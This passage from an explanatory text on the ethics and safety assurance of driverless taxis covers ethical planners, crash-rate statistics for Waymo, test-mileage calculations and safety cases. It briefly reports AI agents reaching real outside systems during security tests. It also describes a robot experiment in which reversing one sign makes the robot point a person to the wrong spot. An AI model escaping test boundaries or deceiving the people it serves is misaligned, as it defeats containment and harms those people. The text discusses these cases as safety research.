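The proof assumes that the planner's labels are correct, so a verified agent can still choose the wrong plan if the planner has no information about the member of staff. The method also records only whether a plan might break a principle, not how likely that is or how bad the result would be. This is tolerable for a rare emergency on a runway, but a taxi using the same ranking on a street would wreck a parked car to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of touching a pedestrian.

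People supply the ranking, and they may disagree. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that asking stakeholders for their values does not guarantee that such a system is correct, because some dilemmas have no agreed solution. They want researchers to work out more systematically which ethical properties a machine should have.

### One changed line

A machine that can predict what will help people can also predict what will harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018) with two humanoid robots, one playing a person. The "person" had to walk to one of two spots, one of which brought a reward and the other a penalty. The second robot knew which was which. About once a second, it considered walking to either spot, pointing to either spot or doing nothing, and predicted where each action would leave both robots.

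Let *h* be the score for the person's predicted outcome and *r* the score for the robot's own. One line of code determined which the robot tried to maximise:

| Quantity maximised | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| *h* | Pointed out the right spot when the person was heading for the wrong one |
| *r* | Went to the right spot itself, even if it blocked the person |
| −*h* | Pointed to the wrong spot when the person was heading for the right one |

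The researchers worry about manufacturers who secretly favour their own interests, users or technicians who choose bad settings, and hackers who alter a whole fleet. They suggest encrypting the ethical rules, giving users no way to adjust them, and having the robot check them against a secure server. If the check fails, the robot would keep operating without explicit ethics. They expect determined attackers to get past these safeguards, and they seriously doubt that driverless cars should make explicit ethical decisions.

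The experiment shows that someone who already has access to the code can easily make the change. The researchers did not compare ethical robots with ordinary ones, so we can't conclude that ethical robots are easier to corrupt. Any driverless taxi has to predict where pedestrians will go and avoid them, so reversing a sign in an ordinary planner's code might be just as dangerous.

A separate Simplex-style safety layer, which blocks any path that would hit a pedestrian, is better protection. It needs no setting for whose harm counts, so an attacker has no such setting to reverse. The layer would not stop subtler abuses, such as a company letting its taxis pass cyclists slightly too close to save time. To detect that, someone outside the company would need to see the settings and the passing distances.

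### The Moral Machine and its critics

The best-known research on ethics in driverless cars concerns crashes in which someone is bound to die. The Moral Machine, an online survey from MIT, collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, participants chose who should survive by deciding whether the car stayed on course or swerved. According to MIT News, the strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, many lives over few, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included many in Asia.

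These results offer little guidance on what a taxi should do. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes that in the survey's scenarios the car recognised everyone with complete certainty and knew exactly who would die. A real taxi may be unable to tell whether the shape ahead is a person, and if it had time to work out everyone's age, it could probably use that time to brake.

Popularity is also a poor guide to what is right. *Machine Ethics: Do Androids Dream of Being Good People?* illustrates this with a hypothetical school that teaches children to imitate the majority. Parents would be outraged, because ethics requires people to question what most others think.

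The philosopher Geoff Keeling defends the study of such dilemmas in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019). He rejects four arguments for ignoring them, including the claims that they will not happen and that they address the wrong question. But he had earlier objected, in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), to a proposal to program cars to follow the judgements people make in simulated crashes. The two positions are consistent because an invented dilemma can help people test a principle even if nobody treats the majority's answer as an instruction.

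Some researchers now combine public intuition with expert judgement. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a recent study of moral judgement in realistic traffic simulations, describes this approach. The simulations improve on the survey's stark choices, but someone still has to decide what happens when the experts and the public disagree.

### Germany's rules

Germany's transport ministry appointed a commission of 14 people, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car executives and a bishop. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules, several of which limit how a car may choose between people:

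- Regulators should license automated driving only if it promises to cause less harm than human driving.
- Designers should prevent dilemmas from arising, for example by making cars drive defensively or restricting where they operate.
- When harm is unavoidable, the car must put human life above property and animals.
- The car must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
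- Those who create the risk of travel must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

Like the survey's participants, the commission puts people before animals, but it forbids favoring the young. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving wrote into law the priority for human life and the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics.

The ban still allows a taxi to recognise children and use their age to estimate danger, because this does not put a value on their lives. A child near a parked van is more likely than an adult to run out, so the taxi may slow down more for a child.

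The rules are less clear about whether the number of victims should matter. They prohibit offsetting victims against one another, yet the commission accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. One way to reconcile these positions is to distinguish a policy adopted before anyone knows who will be at risk from a decision to sacrifice an identifiable person. The commission offers no formula for a true choice between one life and another, and holds that nobody can program such decisions in a way that is beyond ethical question.

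### Spreading everyday risk

A taxi may never face a choice between two deaths, but it shifts small risks between people all day. If it moves away from a cyclist, it moves closer to oncoming traffic. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, present a planner that makes these choices explicit. It repeats four steps:

1. Generate many possible paths, and estimate the risk that each creates for every road user. Risk is the chance of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate uses speed, mass, angle and point of impact, but not age or sex.
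2. Exclude paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no others remain.
3. Calculate a cost for each remaining path from its risk, comfort and progress. If every path exceeds the limit, count only risk.
4. Follow the cheapest path briefly, then plan again.

The risk part of the cost is:

*J* = *bB* + *eE* + *mM* − *bR*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *B* | Average risk across all road users |
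| *E* | Average difference in risk between each pair of road users |
| *M* | Greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that reduces its influence |
| *R* | A reduction for risk to people who are responsible for creating it |
| *b*, *e*, *m* | Weights that somebody has to choose |

An invented example shows why one principle is not enough. A taxi comes up behind a cyclist while a car approaches from the other direction. It can pass close to the cyclist, pass wide, or wait behind. The figures are risks in millionths:

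| Option | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Pass wide | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the taxi must pass, minimising total risk favours the close pass, which has a total of 8 rather than 11, but protecting the worst-off person favours the wide pass, where nobody's risk is above 4.

If the designers add the principles together, the result depends on the weights they choose. The average risk is 2.67 for the close pass and 3.67 for the wide one, and the average difference in risk between pairs is 3.33 and 0.67. With equal weights for the average, the difference and the highest risk, the total is 12 for the close pass and about 8.3 for the wide one. The close pass has the lower total only if average risk gets more than about 4.7 times the weight of each of the others.

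The planner's own worst-off term, *M*, differs in using harm without probability. If hitting the cyclist would cause a harm of 0.6 in either pass, *M* is the same for both. A harm of 0.6 is also far larger than risks of a few millionths, so equal weights do not guarantee equal influence. In this example, the designers would have to raise 0.6 to a power of about 27 to bring it down to one millionth.

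Waiting is better than both passes on every measure and delays the passenger by perhaps 20 seconds. A maximum acceptable risk of 3.5 millionths per person would rule out both passes, so the taxi would wait. Setting that limit may well matter more than choosing between the principles, because it determines how much danger the taxi may create to save time.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which counted only the risk to its own vehicle, and a standard one, which did not factor in risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner produced much lower risks than the selfish one for pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car, while the risk to the car was similar. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car, because a collision hurts them more.

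The simulated crashes provided weaker evidence. Total harm to people outside the car was similar for the ethical and selfish planners, and there were few crashes to compare. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. The risk estimates covered only uncertainty about where others would go, not the chance that the car had failed to detect someone.

The team left *R* out of the test, and a taxi company should be wary of it too. With *R*, the planner would treat someone who breaks a traffic rule as partly responsible and give their risk less weight. That might discourage adults from stepping out to make taxis stop, but it would also reduce protection for a child who runs into the road. The researchers acknowledge that the software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing an attacker.

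They want society to agree on the weights but also see a place for individual choice, which is hard to defend in a taxi. They cite evidence that passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them whatever the harm to others, and the cyclist has no say in the passenger's settings. Letting passengers choose would also create the adjustable ethics that Vanderelst and Winfield warn against. A regulator could instead set one risk limit and one range of weights for every company, after the kind of public process used for other standards of behaviour.

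### Should anyone build an artificial moral agent?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examine the usual reasons for giving machines moral reasoning, such as preventing harm, earning public trust and improving on human judgement. They find these inadequate and argue that companies should not develop such machines for sale until supporters offer better ones. Preventing harm, for instance, may require only a safe machine. A lift that stops when its doors are blocked protects people without moral reasoning.

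Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan reply in *Making Moral Machines* (2021) that there are strong reasons to continue developing moral machines, provided developers act responsibly. They would rather ask which kinds suit which purposes than accept or reject them all.

In their editorial, Winfield and colleagues answer the related objection that ethical robots are merely "safety plus". They imagine someone who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole. This keeps the child safe, but the intention behind it also makes it a moral act. They accept that robots have no intentions and argue that an ethical robot embodies the good intentions of its designers. They concede a good deal to the critics by placing the morality in the designers.

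The UK-RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* raises the more practical concern that calling a machine a moral agent might excuse its developers. People must remain responsible whether or not the machine is called a moral agent, so the disagreement that matters to a builder is whether a machine should weigh people's interests against each other while it operates.

An autonomous taxi cannot avoid making ethical choices, because every position in the lane divides risk between its passenger and everyone else. It can make them using fixed limits and published weights, without anyone needing to call it a moral agent. The case for explicit moral reasoning is stronger for a care robot that has to decide whether to press a patient who refuses treatment, because no safe distance or speed limit answers that question. But the Andersons' panel of ethicists disagreed most about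 this subject.

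## Testing, and working out how much a test record proves

A taxi with a proven pull-over controller and sensible limits on risk may still brake late on a wet tram rail. Engineers test the finished machine to find such problems, and must then decide how much a run of good results proves. That is difficult because the worst outcomes are the rarest.

### Simulation, tracks and roads

Simulation lets engineers repeat the parked-van scene thousands of times, move the child's starting point by a few centimetres, and include collisions that nobody would stage with a real person. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven just over 20 million on real roads (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software.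 The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

A test track adds real tyres, brakes and sensors. Engineers can send a dummy on a rail out from behind a real van and measure where the taxi stops. A team can do only a limited number of runs a day, so it should save them for the scenes where the simulator's results are least certain or the possible harm is greatest.

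Road tests add situations that nobody anticipated. But the safety driver prevents some crashes, so a simple crash count makes the software look safer than it is. Developers therefore simulate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counts these simulated collisions alongside real ones from 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators. The result depends partly on how cyclists and other drivers react in the simulation.

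### How a simulator earns credibility

Engineers have to show that a simulator is credible for each use separately, because one that predicts braking well may still produce unrealistic glare. Some simulators give the planner a ready-made list of objects, which tests the taxi's decisions but not its perception. In others, the surrounding traffic follows a recording, so it cannot react when the taxi does something new.

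The basic check is to run the same test in the simulator and on the track. Suppose the simulator predicts that the taxi will stop from 40 km/h in 16 metres on a dry surface, and the track average is 16.2. On a wet surface it predicts 19 metres, but the taxi takes 23. The team can rely on the simulator for dry stops but must correct its tyre model for wet ones. It should then test the corrected model on a different wet surface, because a model adjusted to fit one set of results will fit those results even if it is wrong elsewhere. The corrected simulator in the handover study had this weakness.

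Engineers should also try to reproduce the machine's known failures in simulation. If a real taxi missed a cyclist in low sun but the simulated taxi detects that cyclist every time, the simulator lacks whatever caused the miss. Likewise, the mine drone's simulator did not register collisions with walls, so a thousand clean flights in it would prove nothing about whether the drone hits them.

Tests can also do harm. A car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg. In 2026, AI agents reached real outside systems during security tests, according to Anthropic's September assessment of incidents involving its own models. A test therefore needs its own hazard analysis that covers what happens if the barrier between the test and the outside world fails.

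### How many miles without a failure

Suppose a car has a fixed chance *r* of a fatal failure in each mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. To rule out a rate of *r* with 95% confidence, the company must drive far enough that a car with that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) / *r*, or about 3 / *r*

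Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to American drivers, using figures for 2013:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a single event |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. If nobody had died in that distance, the test would have shown only that the cars' death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Estimating a death rate of about that size to within 20% would have taken about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving before release and would need other methods.

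Driving 275 million miles no longer looks impossible. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and it added at least 92 million in the next six months. At that pace it would cover 275 million miles in about a year and a half. But it could drive that far only because it was already carrying passengers, so the evidence on deaths still comes after the decision to launch. A smaller company may never get that evidence. If the 300 taxis in our example city each drive 150 miles a day, they will need almost 17 years to cover the same distance.

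### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The mileage formula ignores anything known about the car before road testing, though in practice engineers already have proofs, simulations and track results. Bayesian inference combines this earlier evidence, called the prior, with the test record. The usual version requires a complete curve showing how likely every possible failure rate is, and few people could justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only the few beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the curve consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favourable answer.

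In one example from Zhao and colleagues, engineers aim for a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. Before any road test, they are 90% sure they have achieved it. They want to be 95% sure the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

1. The worst case consistent with their belief is a 90% chance that the car only just meets its target and a 10% chance that it is only just worse than a human driver. A much worse car would soon give itself away.
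2. The odds in favour of the good car start at 9 to 1. For 95% confidence they must reach 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by 19/9, or 2.11.
3. The good car is more likely to complete *n* miles without a death, and a clean record multiplies the odds by e^(*dn*), where *d* is the difference between the two death rates. Here *d* is 1.09 − 0.0109, or about 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles.
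4. So *n* = ln(2.11) / *d*, which is about 69 million miles.

The prior evidence reduces the required mileage by about 206 million miles. But if the engineers start out only 10% sure, the same calculation requires 476 million miles, far more than the simple formula does. A death also adds more to the required mileage under this method. To support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the classical calculation requires 243 million miles and the conservative one about 3.9 billion, even with the 90% prior.

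The conclusion therefore depends on whether the 90% confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety layer that engineers can verify separately, and on how often similar systems with similar proofs later turned out to be sound. The driverless taxi industry is too young to have much of that history. Being 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers also looks optimistic when Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about a twentieth of its human benchmark.

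### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, a reduction of 95%, and 841 fewer crashes with any injury, a reduction of 82%.

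These figures are enough to calculate the underlying counts. The unrounded reduction in serious crashes is 94.8%, so the expected number is 55 / 0.948, or 58, and Waymo had about three. The city figures also add up to three, with one in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere. The same calculation for all injury crashes gives about 183, compared with 1,024 expected.

Three is a small number, and luck could have made it one or six. An exact Poisson interval gives the range of long-run averages that fit such a count:

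- The upper limit is the average *m* at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving e^(−*m*)(1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6) = 0.025 gives *m* = 8.77.
- The lower limit is the average at which three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is 0.62.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
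| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance cannot explain the difference in either row. But the intervals are calculated as if the expected numbers were exact, so they do not cover errors in the benchmark. The count of three may also rise, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report.

### Why the same miles settle so little about deaths

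Deaths are much rarer than serious injuries. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the 1.09 in the earlier calculation partly because it counts every vehicle involved rather than every person killed. At this rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

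Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for one, and some of its three serious crashes may have been fatal. The possibilities lead to very different conclusions:

| Fatal crashes involving Waymo | Upper 95% limit | Compared with six expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | At least 38% fewer |
| 1 | 5.6 | At least 7% fewer |
| 2 | 7.2 | Could be 20% more |
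| 3 | 8.8 | Could be 45% more |

In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have only 1.1 over that distance, and would have none about a third of the time, so the record doesn't prove that Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Two fatal crashes over a distance in which human drivers would be expected to have six wouldn't prove it either. It is reasonable to expect a car with far fewer serious crashes to have fewer fatal ones too, but that inference could be wrong if the car had a rare fault that was usually deadly.

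### How fair the human benchmark is

Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because crashes are more common on dense city streets.

A comparison of crash rates also has to use the same unit for both groups. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company knows only its own cars' miles, so the fair measure is crashed vehicles per mile. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's figure with the national number of crashes per mile makes Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should.

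**Unreported crashes.** Companies must report every crash in which anyone claims an injury, but people do not report roughly 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises its estimate of human drivers' crashes to allow for this. Without the correction, the expected number of crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction, so adjusting for unreported crashes cannot have inflated that result.

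Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. They used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not correct for unreported crashes. That correction explains a factor of about 1.5 in the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from the weight Waymo gives to the busiest streets. If that weight is too high, the claimed reduction in crashes is overstated.

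Waymo's own injury crash rate across all its cities is 0.67 per million miles, 55% below the IIHS human rate of 1.49. This comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo, because its figure includes minor injuries that nobody would report to the police. For serious crashes, the human benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for chance to explain the result. The safety benefit is therefore well established, though its exact size remains uncertain.

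The comparison covers only surface streets, so the record cannot support a claim about freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS data. For the same reason, California's decision to bar Waymo from freeways in November does not contradict the record. The cities have almost no snow, and the benchmark does not adjust for time of day. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

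The benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That makes it the right comparison for estimating how many injuries the taxis prevent today, but too easy for the British standard, which refers to careful and competent drivers. Waymo does compare its software with an alert, sober driver in simulation, but nobody records how many miles such drivers travel, so their actual crash rate can't be calculated.

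Crash counts also omit dangerous behaviour that happens to injure nobody, such as Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses.

### Who did the counting

Waymo's staff designed the benchmark, chose the outcomes and wrote the main papers. Their ability to bias the result was limited because the papers passed peer review, the law requires the company to report its crashes to the federal regulator, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. However, the mileage figures come only from Waymo.

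The company follows the RAVE checklist, a set of recommendations for comparing automated and human crash rates after the fact. The recommendations include matching places and definitions of a crash, and reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. The checklist is useful for spotting a bad study, but it is not wholly independent, because Waymo staff and two of the three researchers who wrote the IIHS study helped to write it.

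For its own comparison, the IIHS team read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies. It judged that a reasonable person might have told the police about 159 of them, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. By that count, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and the Austin result was based on two crashes.

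These judgements matter a great deal because the team set aside 308 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor. Human drivers would have had about 203 reportable crashes over the same distance, so the team would have to be wrong about 139 of the 308 for Waymo's advantage to disappear. As a check, the team looked at police involvement and found that police had been involved in 16% of the crashes it judged too minor, across all companies. Adding back 16% of the 308 would still leave Waymo with about 44% fewer crashes than human drivers.

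The reports are a weaker point, since the companies write them. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model classify the same kind of reports. In 26 crashes the recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model identified only seven of these from the text, even though it was told to consider only where the vehicles touched. Human readers may do better, but they rely on the same accounts.

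Empty cars complicate any comparison of injuries. About half of the crashed driverless Waymos in the IIHS study had nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. In Jang's data on all operators, 28% of the more severe driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human-driven ones. Counting only occupied cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public, but it has nothing to do with how well the car drives. Waymo replies that its crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%, which is a good answer for the overall result because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

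Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reports. The study of claims that Britain's transport department cited also compared Waymo with newer cars, which have better safety equipment. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury. These reductions are almost the same as those against all drivers, so the age of other people's cars explains little of the difference. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade body for American insurers, thinks insurers need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before they price automated miles differently.

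### Old miles and new software

Waymo adds together the miles from all its software releases, a common practice in car safety research. At least a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. The total therefore describes the service's history fairly well, but it cannot show that the latest update is safe.

At Waymo's recent pace, a new release covers about 7 million miles in two weeks. Human drivers would have about 1.5 serious crashes over that distance, so a release that had become as dangerous as a human driver would still have a 22% chance of recording none. Injury crashes would reveal the change much sooner, because such a release would be expected to have about 26 instead of the usual five. A company can therefore use frequent, less serious events to catch a bad update, provided that those events have the same causes as the serious ones.

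Conservative Bayesian inference can count some of an old version's miles as evidence for a new one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million death-free miles in the earlier example. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, they need no more miles. If they are 99% sure, they need about 19 million more, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million more. The last figure is larger than 69 million because the calculation leaves out the new version's own design and tests and includes only the probability that it is no worse than the old one. The engineers should therefore collect separate evidence about what the update changed.

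The same reasoning applies when the surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao consider a car that has driven through a winter and will now drive in summer. Its engineers are 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. Extra winter driving soon stops helping, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

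### Other companies and other machines

Waymo's safety record does not show that other companies' driverless vehicles are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers, while Cruise had significantly more. The distances were short, at about 1 million miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise, but the two companies' records were plainly different.

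Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most other companies, because those companies publish little or no mileage. Jang avoided the problem by comparing the mix of crashes instead of the rate. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. This comparison can show where automated cars differ from people but not whether they crash less, since a company could have an ordinary mix of crashes and still have far too many.

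Some machines have no human benchmark. Nobody can fly a drone home through a mine after losing its signal, for example, so the team has to choose an absolute target, such as at most one failed return in 1,000. By the simple formula, it needs about 3,000 successful returns in a row, or 750 hours at 15 minutes each. If it is already 90% sure that the true rate is below one in 10,000, the conservative method requires about 830 returns. Either number is feasible, and Zhao and colleagues make the same point about farm and industrial vehicles in restricted areas. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also suggests that teams may be able to test a complete system sufficiently if they can automate the tests or trust a realistic simulation.

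The formula assumes that the test flights resemble the real ones. Three thousand returns along one tunnel mainly show that the drone can fly along that tunnel. The team should vary the dust, the rockfalls and the point where the signal fails roughly as it expects them to vary underground, and count a return as a failure if the drone avoided a collision only by luck.

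## Writing the assurance case and having it judged

By now the taxi company has hazard analyses, proofs, simulations and a test record. An assurance case connects these to the conclusion that the taxi is safe enough to carry passengers, so that people outside the team can check the reasoning and decide whether to accept it.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after the fire at the Windscale reactor. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how other industries followed after disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets a goal, and the company chooses how to meet it and defends that choice in the safety case. Goals go out of date more slowly than detailed rules, which is useful for cars whose software changes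 every few weeks. The drawback is that the company writes the argument for its own product.

### A small case for the parked van

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Engineers often draw the case as a tree of boxes in Goal Structuring Notation, which was developed at the University of York in the 1990s, but a table is enough for a small case.

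Suppose the company claims that, within its ODD, the taxi poses an acceptably low risk to anyone who steps out from behind a parked van. It supports this with six smaller claims, using invented evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h is slow enough beside a parked van | Stopping-distance calculation, and video of where people step out | The taxi stops in about 7.5 metres, and nearly everyone in the video steps out further ahead than that |
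| The taxi detects each van from at least 25 metres away | 20,000 test images of vans parked in the city | Slowing gently from 40 to 25 km/h takes about 24 metres, and the images resemble those the taxi will record |
| The taxi keeps to the limit beside every van it detects | Model checking of the speed controller | The check covers every state the controller can reach |
| The runtime monitor brakes if the main software goes too fast | 500 track runs with a deliberately faulty controller | The monitor reacts to the speed, whatever caused it |
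| The brakes achieve 6 metres per second squared | Track tests | The track surface matches the city's streets |
| Collisions with people who step out too close for the taxi to stop are rare enough to accept | An estimate from the video, compared with a careful and competent driver | The regulator has accepted this standard |

The third column is the argument. Without it, a reviewer would have to guess why 20,000 images are enough or why test-track results are relevant to a street.

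### Attacking the case

A defeater is a reason to doubt a case. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The claim fails if the drone meets unexpected turbulence higher up.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the claim, even if the claim happens to be true. The parked-van case is open to both:

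| Claim under attack | Defeater | Kind | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | On the wet track, the taxi took 23 metres to stop from 40 km/h | Rebutting | Lower the speed limit in rain |
| Speed limit | Outside a school at closing time, children often step out five metres ahead | Rebutting | Limit the taxi to 15 km/h there, from which it stops in 3.5 metres |
| Detection | Few of the images show vans at night in rain | Undercutting | Collect and test more of these images |
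| Monitor | In the track runs, the monitor received the van's exact position | Undercutting | Repeat the runs using only the monitor's own radar |
| Keeping to the limit | The engineers checked an older release of the controller | Undercutting | Repeat the check for every release |

The wet road weakens the assurance case most. Allowing half a second for reaction, a stopping distance of 23 metres implies braking at only about 3.5 metres per second squared. From 25 km/h the taxi would then need about 10.3 metres to stop, so it would just hit a child who stepped out ten metres ahead. From 20 km/h it would stop in about 7.1 metres, slightly less than it needs from 25 km/h on a dry road.

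This repair invalidates another claim, because slowing gently from 40 to 20 km/h takes about 29 metres, so detecting a van from 25 metres away is no longer enough. The team has to follow every change through the whole case, and that is much easier when the case shows which claims depend on each other.

### What UL 4600 requires

People tend to find the defeaters they already know about. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for autonomous products that work without human supervision, is meant to widen the search. It requires a safety case and lists many subjects for the case to address, such as sensors, maps, maintenance, software updates and people who behave unexpectedly around the vehicle. Some entries are mandatory, and a company may leave out certain others if it records a good reason.

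The standard requires measurements tied to particular claims. For example, the company could count how often its taxis pass a van at more than 25 km/h, and treat a rise in that number as a sign that a claim has become false. An independent assessor must also review the case, but may work for the same company if they are independent enough of the project. The standard does not prescribe a design, a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

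Long lists of prompts help most with known problems. A prompt about worn or wet brakes might have led the team to the wet track sooner. But a company can give a poor answer to every prompt, so the assessor has to judge the answers as well as count them.

### How Assurance 2.0 treats doubt

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want most steps in an argument to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true too. The test is to look for a case where all the smaller claims are true but the larger one is false.

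The parked-van case fails this test. All six claims could be true and the taxi could still hit a child ten metres ahead, because none of them states that the taxi detects the child and starts braking within half a second. The calculation depended on this, but nobody wrote it down. The case therefore needs a seventh claim, with evidence about how quickly the taxi detects people who are partly hidden.

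Assurance 2.0 looks at confidence from three perspectives, which *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) calls positive, negative and residual:

- **Positive:** the team builds a sound argument and estimates how strongly the evidence supports each claim.
- **Negative:** the team searches for defeaters and tries to resolve them. It may also build a counter-case, which argues that the taxi is unsafe.
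- **Residual:** someone decides whether to accept the doubts that remain.

The aim is an "indefeasible" belief, which roughly means that the team can think of no credible new information that would change the decision.

To judge how strongly evidence supports a claim, the team can ask how likely they would be to get the same evidence if the claim were false. For the claim about the monitor, a good monitor might have a 99% chance of passing a simulated test, and a bad one might have a 60% chance because the simulator gives it the vans' exact positions. If the engineers began with even odds, a pass would raise their confidence only to 62%. On the track, where the monitor has only its own radar, a good one might have a 95% chance of passing and a bad one 10%. Starting from the same even odds, a pass there would raise their confidence to 90%.

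Small doubts about individual claims also add up. If the engineers are 95% sure of each of the seven claims, the chance that all seven are true may be as low as 65%. To be 95% sure of the whole case, however the claims are related, they would need to be about 99.3% sure of each one.

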